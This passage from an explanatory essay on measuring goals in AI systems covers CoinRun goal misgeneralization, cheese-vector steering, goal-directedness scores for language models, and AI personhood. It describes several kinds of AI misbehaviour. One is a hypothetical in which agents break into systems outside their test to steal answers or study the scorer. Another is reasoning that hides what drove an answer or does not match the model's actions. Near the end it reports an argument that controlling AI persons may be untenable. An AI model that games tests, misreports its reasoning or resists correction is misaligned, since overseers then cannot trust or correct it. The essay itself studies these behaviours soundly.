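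Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the scores describe a relation between a system and a way of modelling it, but that doesn't make the scores matters of opinion. Two observers who agree on the possible actions, the outcome and the test conditions should get the same score for a mouse, just as two people who measure a car's speed relative to the road should get the same answer.

Some choices are also better than others. Testing the left-going mouse only with cheese on the left is a poor way to find out whether it is after cheese, because the causal test requires moving the cheese to see what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under such changes might help to separate real goals from ones that happen to fit. It wouldn't settle every question about how finely to describe a goal, because some differences between goals would never affect what the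 mouse does.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help, since different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights. But if the two tasks require different answers to the same inputs, the weights must differ between tasks, because they determine the answers. The result is therefore better evidence that the classifiers missed this difference than that it doesn't exist.

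### Newer measures

A low score may reflect a lack of ability rather than interest. Suppose a mouse always follows its sense of smell, which is right about the cheese's location only 80 per cent of the time. If we treat the mouse as responding to where the cheese is, it scores 0.19 for cheese, although no mouse with the same sense of smell could do better. If we treat it as responding to the smell, it scores 0.69. So the score also depends on what the observer thinks the mouse can detect.

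In 2025, Tom Everitt, who helped develop both the causal test and the 2024 measure, published a method with several colleagues that deals with this more directly. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers first test the system's relevant abilities separately. They then work out how well the system could do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually does.

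*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI systems, describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of the test grades how stable a system's goal is when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily diverted, and one at level 4 maintains goals of its own in different settings. The test is easier to apply to a complicated system than a formula is, but the assessor has to decide what counts as resistance, because a system that ignores an attempt to redirect it might be keeping to its goal or might not have understood the attempt.

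In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internals. They ask a language model to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and compare its steps with the best route. To check that the model isn't just relying on a familiar layout, they rotate or reflect the grid, or swap the start and the goal, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. These changes made no significant difference to its performance.

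They also train classifiers to infer from the model's activations where it represents itself and the goal. This addresses a problem that McGregor and colleagues' framework makes clear, that an observer can't infer a goal from behaviour without knowing what the system believes. Finding the information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, but the researchers can compare it with the model's steps. If the model represents the goal in the wrong place, a step that looks like a mistake on the real grid may be correct for the location it represents.

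## Trained neural networks: which goal, if any, was learned

People who train a neural network choose what to reward, but they don't write its policy. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Pursuing any of several goals may earn the same reward during training, and then we can't tell from the training record which of them, if any, the network has acquired.

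### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned points, 10 in all. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent was good at reaching the coin.

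Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this "goal misgeneralization", because the agent kept its skills but seemed to use them for something its trainers hadn't rewarded.

Counting coins would have given a misleading picture of the agent's goal. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since any agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. What an agent does after missing the coin is more informative. One agent that was trained differently went back for it, in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

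The test with the moved coin makes it unlikely that the agent was trying to reach the coin, but it could still have been trying to reach the end wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall.

| What the agent might be after | Training level | Coin moved | Wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
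| The end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Going right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Carries on |
| What it did | Ran to the end | Generally ran to the end | Carried on, 114 times out of 114 |

"Going right" might not be a goal, since a simple rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" could produce much of this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that an agent explain the behaviour better than a device does, as Orseau and colleagues define those terms. They tested the definition on paths on a grid, and it correctly classified a path to the goal's old position as an agent's. But they had generated those paths by rule, not with a trained network, and they didn't do the calculation for CoinRun. So the CoinRun experiment is good evidence that the network didn't learn to seek the coin, but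 weaker evidence that it learned to seek anything else.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later handle coins placed anywhere in it.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. If the trainers wanted it to collect lines, it made a mistake, but if they wanted it to collect yellow things, it did well. Whether this counts as misgeneralization therefore depends on what the trainers wanted, which can't be determined from the agent's behaviour.

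### Reading a network at one moment

An engineer who finds a self-aiming gun in a warehouse can trace the wires from its sensor to its motor. A trained network can also be examined at one moment, but it consists of a very large number of unlabelled weights. To find a goal in the network, a researcher has to identify which activations carry information about, say, the coin, and show that the network uses them to choose its moves. How the network uses them also matters, because an agent needs information about the lava it avoids as well as the coins it seeks.

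The CoinRun network was trained using an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that it would stop there, but it never did. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and only the actor's substitute affected where the agent went.

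A better method is to alter something inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) does this with a network that controls a simulated mouse. The researchers compare the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and call the difference the "cheese vector". If three activations were (5, 2, 7) with the cheese and (5, 0, 3) without it, the vector would be (0, 2, 4). When they subtract the vector from the activations as the mouse moves through the maze, the mouse ignores the cheese. The same vector works in mazes with different walls, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

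This is causal evidence, which an observer of the gun could get only by rewiring the gun. But a mouse may ignore cheese either because it no longer wants it or because it no longer notices it. The limit of two squares suggests that the vector mainly encodes that cheese is present. If so, subtracting the vector does more to stop the mouse from noticing the cheese than to stop it from wanting the cheese.

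A second vector raises the same question. The researchers changed a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square, then recorded how the network's activations differed from those in the original maze. Adding this difference to the activations strengthened the mouse's attraction to the corner. The researchers suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. The vector might instead make the network register an open path. To distinguish a change in goal from a change in perception, a researcher could look for an alteration that makes the mouse pass up the cheese while the network's activations still show where the cheese is.

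Rajcic and Søgaard think that a goal need not be wholly inside a system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A researcher who looked inside the mouse would find "yellow" but nothing about cheese. They also cite work on real mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whatever the task's particular goal was. Someone who expected to find a stored picture of the goal could miss such a system. These examples are a good reason not to conclude that a network has no goal just because a search inside it found none. Looking inside can still be useful, because learning that the mouse tracks "yellow" would tell us how to fool it.

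### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

Arghal and colleagues compared the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the representation of the grid they found in its activations. Their classifier correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 per cent of the squares. Even on the largest grids, 15 squares by 15, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, though it recovered the walls less well.

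Arghal and colleagues treated the classifier's output as the model's own map of the grid and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among the best on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the map. They conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

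This conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The real grid accounted for about 87 per cent of the model's moves, slightly more than the map did. An inaccurate map will also make some mistakes look like good moves by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good. We would need to know how many mistakes would look like good moves on a map with random errors. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions makes any set of moves easier to match.

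They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activations. They could read the map from a single layer, but altering a single layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, at particular places in the text. They call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the map causes the moves.

When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

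Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a network trained by reward alone. The network earned points only for opening chests, which used up keys, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys on the screen that showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys had changed from a means to a reward into something like an end. The language model's attraction to keys probably has a different source, since nobody in the experiment had rewarded it for picking them up.

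### Whether a model does its best

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at building or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use the available abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

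A model that acts at random scores 0. One that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 7 centimetres high. The best tower is 17 centimetres high, and a random one averages 16. The model has to measure the blocks, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. If it measures each block nine times and averages the results, it will nearly always build the best tower. If it measures each block only once, it will measure the 7 as taller than the 8 about one time in six, and its towers will average about 16.8 centimetres. A model that measures carefully when asked only for the heights, but measures each block once when building, therefore scores about (16.8 − 16)/(17 − 16), or 0.8.

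Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on tasks with three, four or five blocks. They found the best result that each model's abilities allowed by running simulations based on small separate tests, such as estimating the height of a single block.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | No model clearly made full use of its abilities |
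| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models did |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers, despite random changes to a fifth of its actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | No model clearly made full use of its abilities |

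Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Models did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

These models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. The method separates effort from ability better than earlier measures, but it relies on a model using its abilities fully on the small tests. It also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing such a goal very well. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks goals or has other ones.

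### Whether training confers functions

In CoinRun, only the coin earned points, and the habit of running right became established because it led to coins. Training resembles natural selection in this respect. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. If training confers functions in the same way, the function of the agent's policy is to get coins, and an agent that runs past one is malfunctioning. Its goal, if it has one, is still to go right. Goal and function also differ in the plankton, which move towards a constant level of light and so escape predators. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, whom evolution favoured for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about food and love.

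Unlike natural selection, which works on populations whose members reproduce, training usually changes a single network repeatedly. The network would therefore have acquired no functions under an account that requires ancestors, though it could have some under an account that also counts what gets retained, as some philosophers propose for brains.

In one respect, training gives clearer functions than evolution does. It is hard to say whether selection favoured frogs for catching flies or for catching small dark things, but anyone can look up CoinRun's reward rule, which gives points for the coin and not for reaching the end of the level. Training also has a definite end, at least in this experiment, where the network's weights stay fixed after 200 million steps. Fodor's objection that nobody can say when learning stops and errors begin to count is therefore weaker here.

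Many systems in use have no such clean break. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a programmer who trains a system to spot bank customers who won't repay their loans, then retrains it to minimise the money lost. Suppose one customer wants to borrow £1,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of defaulting, while another wants £100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance. The first version of the system would rate the small loan as riskier. The second would reject the large one, because its expected loss is £5,000, compared with £400 for the small one. The retraining has made the system worse at detecting defaults but better at detecting costly ones. Finally, she trains it on the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, but she no longer knows what the system is looking for.

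Cappelen and Dever ask what could make such a system's output a judgement about a customer, and suggest that this depends on the system's purpose. They list three possible sources of that purpose without arguing for any of them.

| Possible source | What the final loan system would be for | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intentions | Whatever the programmer meant it to do | She meant it to help the bank, which doesn't say what a rejection means |
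| The system's own equivalent of survival | Whatever keeps the bank using it | It could stay in use by looking profitable without being so |
| The people and the system together | Its part in the bank's lending | Someone has to say what the bank's goals are |

The designers' intentions are the obvious choice for the loan system's first version, because the programmer knew exactly what she wanted. They are less straightforward in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues call the coin the "intended objective" but designed the experiment to find out whether the agent would pursue something else. An agent that always found the moved coin would have done what the reward was for, but the experiment would then not have demonstrated the pursuit of a different goal.

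The second source fits the selected-effect account only if we can say what counts as survival. During training, the weights that survive are the ones that earn reward. Once the system is in use, its survival depends on whether people keep it, and they may do so for reasons other than what training rewarded. Under the third source, we could call a rejection a mistake when it harms the bank's lending, even if the programmer had never thought of that kind of case. This source probably best fits a system whose designer no longer knows what it detects, though it moves the question of purpose from the program to the bank.

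### Inferring a motive from what agents write

Suppose a group of AI agents taking a test of hacking ability breaks into a computer system that isn't part of the test. The agents may have wanted to steal the answers or to find out how the test's scorer works. Investigators have a record of the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another.

Actions alone can help separate the two motives. An agent that wants the answers has no reason to keep looking once it has them, but one that wants to understand the scoring does. But the agent could want to understand the scoring in order to get a higher score, so the goal that the investigators identify may serve a further one.

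Unlike a torpedo, the agents provide evidence in words. An observer can use these words to distinguish plans that would lead to the same actions, and may learn of a plan before anyone carries it out. But agents that read one another's messages may repeat one another's reasons, so the same explanation from a hundred agents isn't a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

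Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee matching behaviour either. In one of Everitt and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It then built a poor tower without taking them. A reader who saw only the text might have thought the model was determined to be accurate.

Still, the model that Arghal and colleagues studied seems to have settled on its next move as it wrote out its reasoning. They could predict the move from the model's activations 66 per cent of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, also reports evidence that models can describe tendencies they picked up in training. Models trained to make risky decisions could say that they did so, although the training examples never mentioned this tendency.

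Rajcic and Søgaard object that people use a good deal of their own judgement when they read reasoning logs. Investigators can reduce this problem by predicting what an agent with each motive would do next, then checking what the agent does. A motive that the agents state and that predicts their later actions has much better support than one that only explains a transcript.

### What a goal implies for moral standing

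Even convincing evidence that a network has a goal wouldn't show that it is a person. Ward argues that to be a person, an AI system must have agency, understand that others have beliefs and intentions, be able to communicate with them in language, and be aware of itself. These conditions may not be sufficient even together, because having a body and a continuing identity may matter too.

Ward gives two descriptions of agency and considers them essentially equivalent. In the first, a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. In the second, it has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The CoinRun agent fits the first description better than the second, because it is useful to say that it is trying to get to the right, but it can play only one game. Similarly, it is useful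 to describe a chess program that looks up its moves in a table as having a goal, but it can play only chess. The second description is more demanding and seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether an AI system is an agent in its own right.

Ward takes self-awareness to include the ability to consider one's own goals and change them as a result. A person who notices that he always picks up useless keys can ask himself why and try to stop. Ward knew of no tests for this ability in AI systems, and found the evidence about the other conditions inconclusive.

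Moral standing may require less than personhood. Newborn babies and dogs can't use language or reflect on their goals, but it is wrong to hurt them. Many people would say this is because they can suffer. On that view, showing that a system has a goal does little to establish that it matters morally, because it could pursue the goal without feeling anything when it fails. If having a goal were enough for moral standing, it would be wrong to keep a thermostat from reaching its set temperature.

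*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that consciousness is one possible route to moral standing and that robust agency may be another, even without feeling. The agency it describes involves planning and acting on something like beliefs and desires, which is far more than running to the right.

Which goal a network learned, if any, affects what researchers may ethically do to it. Ward argues that if AI systems are persons, trying to control them and align them with human aims may be ethically untenable. Subtracting a cheese vector from a simulated mouse seems harmless, because the mouse has no view about what it ought to want. If a system could reflect on its goals and object to losing one, researchers would have to justify the same kind of change to it.
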